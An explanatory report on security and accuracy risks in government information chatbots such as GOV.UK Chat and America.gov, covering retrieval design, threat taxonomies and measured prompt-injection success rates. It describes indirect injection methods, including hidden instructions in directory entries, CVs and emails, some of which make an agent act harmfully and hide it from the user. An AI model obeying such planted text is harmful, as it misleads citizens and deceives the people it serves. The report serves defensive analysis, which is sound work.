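# Prompt injection and hallucination in AI systems that serve public information

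## How an AI system answers questions from official sources

A public-information chatbot is a program that answers people's questions about government (how to renew a passport, who qualifies for a benefit) in ordinary sentences. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer piece by piece from the text it receives. Governments have begun to put such chatbots on their websites and apps, and people also ask general assistants such as ChatGPT the same questions. An answer can go wrong because somebody has planted text that misleads the system, as in prompt injection and poisoning, or because the model produces a false statement without any interference, which is called hallucination. Where each of these problems arises depends on how the system turns a question into an answer.

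GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is a good system to study because its builders at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, have published so much about it. The fullest description is GDS's algorithmic transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). It covers the October 2025 pilot, which was limited to 2,000 users over four weeks, so some of its details are out of date. A later engineering post, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), explains the design choices behind the pilot version. GDS quietly released the chatbot to the public in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In August, its designers still called it experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

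The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. The alternative for GOV.UK was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the site's own pages. *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived project page from the Government Digital Service, reports that retrieval was more accurate because the website changes so often. A fine-tuned model would need retraining whenever the rules changed, while a RAG system needs only an updated copy of the page.

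The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) uses the question "How can I apply for free childcare?" as an example.

### What the system can draw on

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The system needs a source collection, the set of documents it may retrieve from, and the whole of GOV.UK, with over 700,000 pages, is too large. The Government Digital Service's record describes a filter that cuts this to about 100,000. The filter uses each page's metadata, such as its document type, to drop whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, along with some that do not suit a chatbot. Developers keep the list of permitted document types in a configuration file, according to *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* (2026). The launch announcement of May 2026 gives a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance. The number changes daily,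 and the two counts may not cover the same content.

This filter sorts pages by kind but does not check whether they are correct. The chatbot depends on the department that published each page for its accuracy.

Pages then enter the collection automatically. *Message Queue consumption*, a piece of technical documentation, describes how GOV.UK's publishing software sends out a copy of every page that a department publishes or changes. GOV.UK Chat checks that the copy is in English, in a format the system can handle, and still in force. If a department has withdrawn the page, the chatbot's software deletes its stored copy. This keeps the collection current, but a mistaken edit can get in as quickly as a correction. One small gap is that the software discards an update without retrying when it meets an error the developers did not foresee, so an old version of a page could remain until somebody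 fixes the code.

Next the software splits each page at its headings into chunks, which it stores and retrieves separately. The *govuk-chat* documentation defines a chunk as usually one heading and the text beneath it. The 100,000 pages yield roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven per page. (The whole site also has about 700,000 pages, but this is a coincidence.) Each chunk keeps the headings above it, because a paragraph on who can apply means little without the name of the scheme.

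In March 2025 the team considered using Google's managed search service for this step but turned it down, for reasons set out in *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025). Google's service automatically split pages by length alone. The team wanted chunks that followed the page's meaning, partly so that an answer could link to the exact part of the page it came from.

### How the search finds a passage

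A parent who asks about "free childcare" may need a page that never uses those words, so the system compares meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A separate model computes an embedding for every chunk in advance and for each question as it arrives. In March 2025 the system still used an OpenAI model for this, but the pilot used Amazon's Titan. The same model must embed both the questions and the chunks, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

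A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows from a common starting point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

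Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the childcare question has the embedding (3, 4), a chunk on childcare support has (4, 3), and a chunk on vehicle tax has (12, −5). For the childcare chunk, the top line is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and the lengths are 5 and 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the vehicle tax chunk, the top line is 3×12 − 4×5 = 16 and the lengths are 5 and 13, so the similarity is 16/65, or about 0.25, which makes the childcare chunk a much closer match.

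GOV.UK Chat runs what *Message Queue consumption* calls a k-nearest-neighbour search, which returns the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The developers choose k. The documentation does not specify the measure of closeness, so cosine similarity illustrates the principle here but may not be the exact formula GOV.UK Chat uses.

This kind of closeness reflects only subject matter. A chunk that gives the wrong age limit for free childcare scores about as well as one that gives the right limit, and a chunk about a similar scheme with different rules may score nearly as well. To compensate for some of this, the team reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, which is used in a second sorting to move more current and relevant material up the list. The Government Digital Service's engineers write that some edge cases remain and that they are still working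 on retrieval. That work is worth the effort because the model can only answer well from a passage that the search has found.

### From the question to the answer

When the parent sends the question, the system uses pattern-matching to look for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then checks for a jailbreak, which is a user's attempt to get output that the operator has ruled out. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026) describes this check as returning a pass or fail.

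The system also has to identify the type of message it has received, which the engineers call question routing. A language model classifies the message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. The chatbot does not give advice, so if a parent asked whether to go back to work, it would point them to something useful instead of offering an opinion. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. The Government Digital Service added this feature after its first pilot, in which some people phrased questions in ways that produced no answer.

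For the childcare question, the software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. It includes the operator's instructions, the parent's question and the retrieved chunks. It also includes earlier messages from the same conversation, so *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page, advises users to clear the chat before they change the subject. Each chunk arrives in JSON, a standard format that labels every item of data, with a description of its page and the headings above it.

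The JSON labels help a person reading the code tell instructions from documents, but the model receives both as a single stream of text. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* describes the last step of retrieval as inserting the content of each search result into the model's prompt, and the labels are simply more text in that prompt. Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a well-built web form passes a visitor's entry to the database separately from the command that handles it, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command. An ordinary language model has only one input. Its makers train it to give the operator's instructions priority over any other text, which helps, but this learned tendency can fail, so the model may still follow a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction.

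The same limit applies to the operator's own rules. GOV.UK Chat's instructions require answers that come only from GOV.UK guidance, and according to the Government Digital Service's record, the system also asks the model to ignore its earlier training. This is only a request, and it doesn't remove what the model learned in training, including whatever it picked up about childcare rules from old news stories and parenting forums. When GOV.UK has only part of the information a user needs, the engineers prefer the system to give a partial answer and acknowledge the gap.

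A further model call checks the draft before the parent sees it. The answer appears an average of 10.7 seconds after the question, with links to the pages it draws on. By the Government Digital Service's own scoring, 90% of answers are accurate. The transparency record's section on human review lists the user as the reviewer, and the chatbot encourages users to open the links and check the answer.

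The record lists Claude Sonnet 4, made by the AI company Anthropic and hosted by Amazon, as the model that wrote the pilot's answers. Amazon retired it on 14 October 2026, and requests to it now fail, according to *Claude Sonnet 4*, the model's page on Amazon's hosting service, AWS. GOV.UK Chat must therefore now run on another model. It is most likely a later Claude, since the team built the system so that it could swap in newer models, and named the Claude family without a version in its March 2026 post. Any accuracy figure or security test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and collection tested, and the model has changed since the pilot.

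### Who can write what the model reads

GOV.UK Chat draws its answers from a closed collection of official pages. It cannot reach the open web or even most other British government sites. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025) gives the national statistics office's website and the Universal Credit service as examples of what lies outside the collection. To plant text in the system's sources, an outsider would have to get it onto a GOV.UK page of a permitted type, but anyone can type text into the question box.

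A general assistant that searches the open web is in a weaker position, because anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into its context. If someone asks about free childcare, it may retrieve the GOV.UK page, a newspaper's summary from two budgets ago, or a site built last week to attract that search. People use these assistants for official business. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, has tested leading models on more than 22,000 artificial "citizen queries", comparing the replies with the authoritative answers on GOV.UK.

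In the third arrangement, the public writes the source documents and officials read the AI system's summaries. For example, a ministry invites comments on a proposed rule, receives thousands, and uses a language model to summarise them. Anyone can comment, including interested parties, and the ministry cannot exclude them because the purpose is to read what they submit. There is also no authoritative page to check the summary against. A correct summary fairly reports what the submissions contain, so someone has to read many of them to verify it.

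### America.gov

The largest recent case is America.gov, whose chatbot answers from a closed collection. The White House launched the site on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of the government, runs it. Stan reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026) that the chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. It uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

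America.gov draws on 29,000 official sites, while GOV.UK Chat takes its pages from one website with one publishing system. The reliability of an America.gov answer may therefore depend as much on a small office's neglected site as on a large department's, and an intruder has many more sites to attack.

Some answers come from a cache, a store of earlier replies that the site can reuse for up to two hours. This saves time and money, but it can also send one bad answer to many people who ask the same question, and a correction to the source page may take a while to show. Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that colleagues got different replies to the same questions on the same morning. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered several innocent explanations: chance variation in a model's output, differences between Gemini and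 Grok, or cached answers. Outsiders could not tell which was right because the configuration was not public and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the site's guardrails, the automatic checks that can block a question or an answer. GOV.UK Chat also keeps its exact guardrail rules private, but outsiders can at least follow the route a question takes.

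For now the American site only answers questions. From 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for and track services such as passports and Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The president's executive order gives the White House budget office 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect. According to Stan, the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and exempts tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Once a chatbot can submit forms, a planted instruction could affect what it submits as well as what it tells people.

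### Misled, or simply wrong

Prompt injection is text that somebody writes to make a model follow their instructions instead of the operator's. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it reads as a single stream of text. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions into the question box. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a document or web page that the model later reads as data, and the victim is the person who asked the question, who may never see them.

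Poisoning means adding or altering source documents so that the system repeats a falsehood. The poisoned text does not need to contain instructions. A false figure in a plausible paragraph is enough, because the search ranks text by subject and the model is instructed to rely on what the search returns. The system can therefore follow its rules perfectly and still repeat the falsehood. An answer that accurately repeats a poisoned page also scores well on groundedness, which is a measure of how well the retrieved text supports an answer.

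Hallucination usually means that a model, without being attacked, presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The *About GOV.UK Chat* page describes nearly the same problem when it warns that AI tools can "confidently provide false information or facts".

Suppose the chatbot gives the parent the wrong income limit for free childcare. An intruder may have changed the figure on the official page, which is poisoning. The page may instead show the right figure but contain hidden text that steers the model to another one, which is indirect prompt injection. Or the page may be correct and have no hidden text, but the model has mixed up the limits of two schemes, which is hallucination. The parent reads the same confident sentence in all three cases. Opening the link would expose the hallucination, and probably the injection too, because the visible page shows the true limit. It would not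 expose the poisoning, because the official page itself shows the false figure.

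## Which threat categories apply

Several organisations publish lists of what can go wrong with language-model systems, and an agency that runs a chatbot can use them as checklists. Some cover only deliberate attacks, while others include unintended errors. None is specific to public information, so an agency has to work out which entries matter for its service.

### What each list covers

OWASP (2026), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that gives away security guidance. It published the third edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026 (LLM stands for large language model). Four of the ten categories describe ways in which a citizen could get a wrong answer. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells security testing, explains them in detail:

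- Prompt injection is any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including text in a retrieved page.
- Data and model poisoning covers corrupted data at any point where a system takes it in, so it includes an altered web page as well as altered training data.
- Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search by meaning (a vector is a list of numbers, such as an embedding). They can cause harm even if the retrieved text contains no instructions.
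- Misinformation is wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a decision. It includes hallucination but is broader.

Earlier editions ranked the categories by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 recorded incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by another security company, the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first, as in previous editions, although the incident count alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh, up from ninth.

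OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the low injection count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed attacks or attackers rarely attempted them. For a service that only answers questions, the incident record is probably the better guide to everyday problems, because a model can give wrong answers without any attacker.

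The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers attacks and other risks in separate documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out its taxonomy of attacks, known as AI 100-2. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's catalogue entry (2026). In NIST's terms, an attacker who makes a chatbot give a wrong benefit amount has violated its integrity. If the chatbot makes the same mistake with no attacker involved, the taxonomy does not apply.

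NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, fills much of that gap. It lists twelve risks, covering both deliberate and unintended harm. One is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination. Another is information integrity, which includes how generative AI makes misleading content easier to produce and spread. This risk matters most for assistants that search the open web, because they may use such content as a source. The profile puts prompt injection and data poisoning under information security.

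MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It now updates the catalogue monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones.

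MITRE's ATLAS divides the subject more finely than OWASP does. *RAG Poisoning* covers placing malicious content, either a false statement or a hidden instruction, in data that a RAG system indexes. *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing text so that users' questions will retrieve it. *False RAG Entry Injection* covers retrieved text containing a passage that the model mistakes for a separate document. The operator cannot simply delete the false document, because the collection holds no such entry.

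### Who could cause the harm

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by their access, because access can determine how hard an attack is and whether it is possible at all. Most of these attacker types fit a public-information service, with some adjustment.

An ordinary user who can send questions and read the replies can attempt a jailbreak, try to extract the operator's hidden instructions, or slow the service by sending many requests that need heavy computation. If the chatbot only answers questions, a user who tricks it mostly just gets a bad answer, though a screenshot of that answer may embarrass the agency.

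A member of the public who can publish or submit text is more dangerous to other people, because the system may use that text in its answers to them. Planting text is hardest in a closed collection, such as the one GOV.UK Chat uses, and easiest in a public consultation.

Insiders with editing rights can change an official page directly. Staff who run the chatbot may be able to change its instructions, stored documents or logs. An outsider who steals an editor's password gains the editor's access, so controls on insiders have to cover stolen accounts too.

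A supplier, such as Anthropic or Amazon in GOV.UK Chat's pilot, provides the model, the embeddings or other software. Anyone who tampered with a supplier's model could affect every service that uses it. Suppliers can also cause problems without malice, for example by replacing a model that an agency has tested with one it has not.

One person can hold several of these positions. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, then plants text on a public web page and waits for the system to retrieve it.

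The table below mostly uses OWASP's names. It splits prompt injection into two kinds because different people can cause each one, and it adds outdated sources, which have no OWASP category of their own.

| Category | Stage of the pipeline | Who could cause it | Access needed | Effect on the citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Question | An ordinary user | The question box | Little effect on other people while the service only answers questions |
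| Indirect prompt injection | Retrieved text in the context | A member of the public or an insider | A way to publish, submit or edit text that the system reads | An answer that follows a stranger's instructions |
| Data and model poisoning | Source collection, or the model's training | A member of the public, an insider or a supplier | A way to add or change sources or training data | A false fact, perhaps with a link that supports it |
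| Outdated source | Source collection | The department that owns the page, by neglect | None | Last year's rule or amount |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Search | Anyone who can add text, or another user of a shared system | A way to add text or send questions | The wrong passage, or a leak of private records |
| Misinformation, including confabulation | Writing of the answer | Nobody on purpose | None | A confident false statement |
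| Supply chain | Model and software, at launch or after an update | A supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Control of a model or component | Errors across many answers, or an outage |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Context, answer and logs | A user, an insider or a careless operator | The question box or the logs | Private details reach other people |
| Hidden context exposure | Context | An ordinary user | The question box | None directly, but it can help with other attacks |
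| Improper output handling | Display or further use of the answer | A careless developer, and anyone who can steer the answer | A way to influence the answer | Harmful code on the page, or a fault in a connected system |
| Excessive agency | Tools and accounts that the model can use | An operator who grants too many permissions, and anyone who then misleads the model | A service that can act | A claim or application changed without consent |
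| Unbounded consumption | Every call to the model | An ordinary user | The question box | A slow or unavailable service |

### When the service can read records or act

For a read-only service such as GOV.UK Chat, the serious categories are indirect prompt injection, poisoning, misinformation and weaknesses in the search, because they change what a citizen reads. Excessive agency hardly applies, because the chatbot cannot change anything. Hidden context exposure is a small problem as long as the operator's instructions contain no secrets. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports the project's advice that developers should assume users can discover those instructions, and should keep passwords and other credentials out of them.

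Privacy matters even in systems that serve public information, because people type personal details into the question box. GOV.UK Chat's pattern-matching for contact and card details would miss a user's description of an illness.

The risk grows when a service can look up personal records. Suppose a claimant asks about a letter from the benefits office, and the system searches a store of everyone's letters. If the search ranks letters by meaning without checking who may see them, it could retrieve somebody else's. SC Media notes that in systems shared by several customers, attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when login controls are in place. Respan adds that private data can leak through logs and retrieved chunks as well as the final answer.

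Excessive agency becomes a serious threat when the service can take actions. OWASP traces it to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and actions that nobody has to confirm. For example, a chatbot that only needs to read a claim might use an account that can also change it. The category rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and the vote and the incident record gave consistent results for it.

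Other threat categories also get worse when a system can use tools. Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in a system that can write to a database. Misinformation also does more damage, because the system may act on a wrong figure before anyone can open the link and check it. MITRE's ATLAS has a separate entry for systems with tools, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers malicious content placed where a tool will fetch it.

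In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that use tools and act with some independence. America.gov will probably need both lists once it starts to handle applications from the public.

Agencies' internal systems may reach this point before their public chatbots. The British government's guidance on prompt risks, *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems that use generative AI are also open to attack. *Prompt Injections*, published the same month by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, judges that these attacks are likely a growing threat to state and local governments. It cites public reports that attackers are already testing them as a way to steal information and get into networks.

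### One wrong benefit amount

Suppose a weekly benefit rose from £80 to £84 in April. In June a claimant asks the chatbot how much the benefit pays, and the chatbot answers £80. This error could have happened in at least four ways, and each needs a different control.

If the department forgot to update its page, the model has reported its source correctly, and checking the answer against the page won't reveal the error. A rule that flagged every benefit page left unchanged since the April increase would have caught it. Natanzi and Tang include outdated documents among the weaknesses of retrieval and suggest freshness checks. OWASP's misinformation category fits the resulting answer, but NIST's attack taxonomy and ATLAS have no category for a page that someone forgot to update.

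The model may also give a wrong answer from a correct page. For example, the page might list £84 for this year and, further down, £80 for last year, and the model might give the older figure. OWASP would call this misinformation and NIST would call it confabulation. A freshness check would not catch the mistake, because the page is up to date. Comparing the answer with the source could catch it, but only if the check links each amount to its year, because "£80" appears in the text.

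A third possibility is that somebody outside government published a convincing page that gives the amount as £80, and the system retrieved it. The answer again matches its source, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. A list of approved sources would have kept the page out. OWASP would classify this as data poisoning, and in ATLAS it is RAG poisoning.

Finally, someone with editing rights may have changed £84 to £80 on the official page. A list of approved sources would not catch this, because the page is on it. A freshness check could make matters worse, because the page looks recently updated. A rule that a second person must approve any change to a benefit amount would have helped, as would a log of who changed what. Natanzi and Tang recommend both against insider threats. For attacks from outside content, they recommend approved-source lists and labels that record where a text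 came from. OWASP and MITRE use the same category names for the insider's edit as for the planted page, so an agency that worked only from those names could choose the wrong protection.

The approval rule would catch an honest typing error as well as sabotage. Staff need to find out where the wrong figure entered the system, which requires a copy of the chunks the model received and the edit history of the page they came from. If the chunks support only £84 as the current rate, the model introduced the error. If they give £80 as the current rate, the error came from the page, and the page's owner and edit history should show whether it was outdated, planted or altered.

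### Overlaps and gaps

A planted page can belong to several categories at once. If it contains a false amount and a hidden instruction, and is worded to rank highly in the search, OWASP's categories of poisoning, prompt injection and vector weaknesses could all apply. Incident counts are therefore hard to compare between agencies unless they agree on how to label such cases.

Definitions differ too. *AI Insights* treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct attacks with different goals, while Natanzi and Tang accept that a jailbreak can be a type of prompt injection. OWASP's numbering also changes between editions. LLM06 is excessive agency in the 2025 list and unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, so a contract that cites a number should also give the year. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps its categories to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's AI 600-1. Invicti's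 list of the nine does not include NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, so an agency that uses that taxonomy has to map the categories itself.

Ordinary neglect gets less attention than attacks do. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out studies of ordinary RAG quality. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 42 began with corrupted sources, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focused on protecting the source collection. Thirty-one of the attack papers dealt with questions or records that the attacker could not know in advance, compared with 2 of the defence papers. These counts do not measure danger, but a public chatbot gets unpredictable questions every day, and few of the defences surveyed were designed for them.

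## How instructions hidden in text take over an answer

Prompt injection works because an ordinary language model has no enforced boundary between the text it should act on and the text it should only read. The model generates an answer one token at a time, often a word or part of one, by calculating which token is likely to come next. The operator's rules and the retrieved pages go into the same calculation. Training gives the rules priority, but nothing outside the model enforces that priority.

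### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have met a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a council's website has a box where residents type a street name to find their bin collection day. If a careless developer wrote code that pastes whatever the resident types into the middle of an SQL command, a visitor could type a piece of SQL instead of a street name, and the database would run it, perhaps revealing or deleting other people's records.

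The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the street name, and sends the resident's text separately. If someone types SQL into the box, the database looks for a street with that name and finds none.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) and argues that this remedy has no equivalent for language models. It works because a database handles commands and values differently. A model only predicts the next token, so developers have no separate place to put untrusted text safely. They can label a retrieved page as data, train the model to give it less authority, or scan it for signs of an attack. In David C's view, these measures all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He gives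 the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model, and he advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

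This argument is convincing about how models work, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. An SQL injection that works once will usually keep working until somebody fixes the code, whereas a prompt injection may work on one model and fail on another, or work only once in every hundred times a model reads it. The size of the risk therefore has to be measured.

### How a planted sentence reaches an answer

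In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and to *Not What You've Signed Up For* by Greshake and colleagues (2023). The 2023 paper described indirect injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the AI system. Xu and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with establishing this line of attack on systems that retrieve documents.

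Imagine a council whose chatbot answers from its own website. The site includes a directory of nurseries, and each nursery writes its own entry. One owner adds a sentence that tells AI systems to recommend that nursery above the others and to link to its booking page. (A false claim with no instruction in it would be poisoning.)

The directory is on an official site, but the council did not write the entry. Official sites carry plenty of text from outside sources, such as employers' job adverts, comments on planning applications, consultation responses, and attachments from contractors or members of the public.

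Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) show who plants such instructions on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Site owners had placed 78% of them, 20% were in text hosted for someone else, such as a job advert, and 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users. The hosted text and comments matter most for an official collection, because a department has no obvious reason to attack its own chatbot.

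The nursery owner would probably hide the sentence, since parents read the directory too. Web pages contain a lot of text that browsers don't display, including programmers' notes and descriptions written for search engines. Page authors can also make ordinary text invisible, for example by matching its colour to the background. Software that extracts a page's text may collect all of this. In PDF attachments, the software reads a text layer that may not match what a person sees. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their injections in parts of a page that browsers never display, and styling hid many of the rest.

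About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a web server sends ahead of a page. GOV.UK Chat would never read these headers because it receives its pages directly from the government's publishing software, but an assistant that browses the open web might.

The hidden sentence has no effect until somebody asks a question that retrieves it. The nursery's entry is about childcare, so the search will probably find it when a parent asks about local nurseries, and the hidden sentence will be retrieved too if it is in the same chunk. An instruction in a chunk about an obscure subject might go unretrieved for months, which makes it hard to connect a strange answer with a recent edit. Retrieving more text also increases the risk a little. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, found that instructions concealed in a page's code succeeded slightly more often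 when their system retrieved ten chunks for each question instead of three.

The software then copies the chunk into the model's context, and the format of the copy affects how often the model follows an injection. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained injections, and supplied the pages in four formats. When given plain text, the smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because structure gives the model some evidence that a sentence came from, say, a programmer's note rather than the article. RAG systems often remove that evidence by converting pages to plain text before splitting them into chunks.

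If the model follows the hidden sentence, the parent may get a different recommendation, or the usual list of nurseries with one extra link. Both kinds of instruction appear on real websites. On one site, Khodayari and colleagues found 359 pages with instructions for AI systems to send users to a different website. On another, they found 540 pages with instructions to cite that site as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source.

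An attack can also make the system leave something out, which is harder to notice. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues designed, a marketing email contains instructions for the user's AI assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A benefits chatbot could do similar damage by answering correctly about a rejected claim but omitting the right to appeal. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that make a system refuse to answer, and a citizen could easily mistake the refusal for a gap in the guidance.

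### What people have planted so far

Injections are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. Most were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. More than half told AI systems to produce nonsense, and many others tried to stop companies from copying personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. The injections most relevant to public information were the 1,521, on 139 sites, that tried to improve the reputation of a product, a source or a person.

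Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. One site directed AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Some instructions were benign, such as requests to add useful context to summaries. Google judged most attempts unsophisticated, but the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

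Both searches began with phrases common in injections, so they would have missed an instruction in unusual wording. This method finds crude attacks most easily, which may partly explain why both teams found mostly crude ones. Google's search also left out most social media. Neither search established that any of these texts changed an answer somebody relied on.

### How often an injection succeeds

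Published attack success rates run from 0.1% to over 90%, largely because the tests measure different things. In some tests, a model reads documents and writes something from them. Guo and Wei built a RAG system over 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with planted instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers 3,000 trials in which models did tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection using industrial documents that contained injections.

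Other tests involve agents, models that can use tools and take actions. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick agents into doing something harmful and concealing it from the user. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Fable 5.1, including a test with 1,804 attacks taken from such competitions and another with an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

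| Test | What the model was doing | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, 13 models | Summarising web pages | One per trial | Up to 8% on plain text, 0.2% to 1.1% with structure preserved |
| Guo and Wei, older open models | Answering from user-written pages | One per question | 24.9% |
| Guo and Wei, the same system | Answering from 2,350 real blogs, forums and product documents | One per question | 22.7%, or 28.9% with adapted attacks |
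| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Industrial paperwork | One per trial | 65.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | Acting as an agent | Many, with the rate given per attempt | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Acting as an agent, against attacks from past competitions | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a web browser | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, with a success in 10 of 110 scenarios |
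| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Writing code, against the practised attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, with a success in 38 of 40 scenarios |
| VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |

The figures for Guo and Wei and for the Claude models in the last four rows are rates without added defences against injection.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 17.8% per attempt, eight attempts would give about 79%. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 took 200 attempts to reach roughly that level, which suggests that they succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. VentureBeat also reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a coding test.

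Every relevant question put to a public chatbot is another chance for the planted text to work, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. If the nursery owner's sentence worked one time in a thousand, 5,000 such questions would produce about five altered answers, and the council would have no easy way to tell which ones they were.

The definition of success matters as much. In the competition, an attack usually had to trigger a specific harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply. An attacker who only wants to put a wrong sentence in an answer has to do much less. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks meant to falsify the output succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to leak data succeeded in 61% to 71%. The agent results may therefore understate how easily an injection can corrupt an answer. But the competitors could read the earlier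 conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks on agents in a single exchange.

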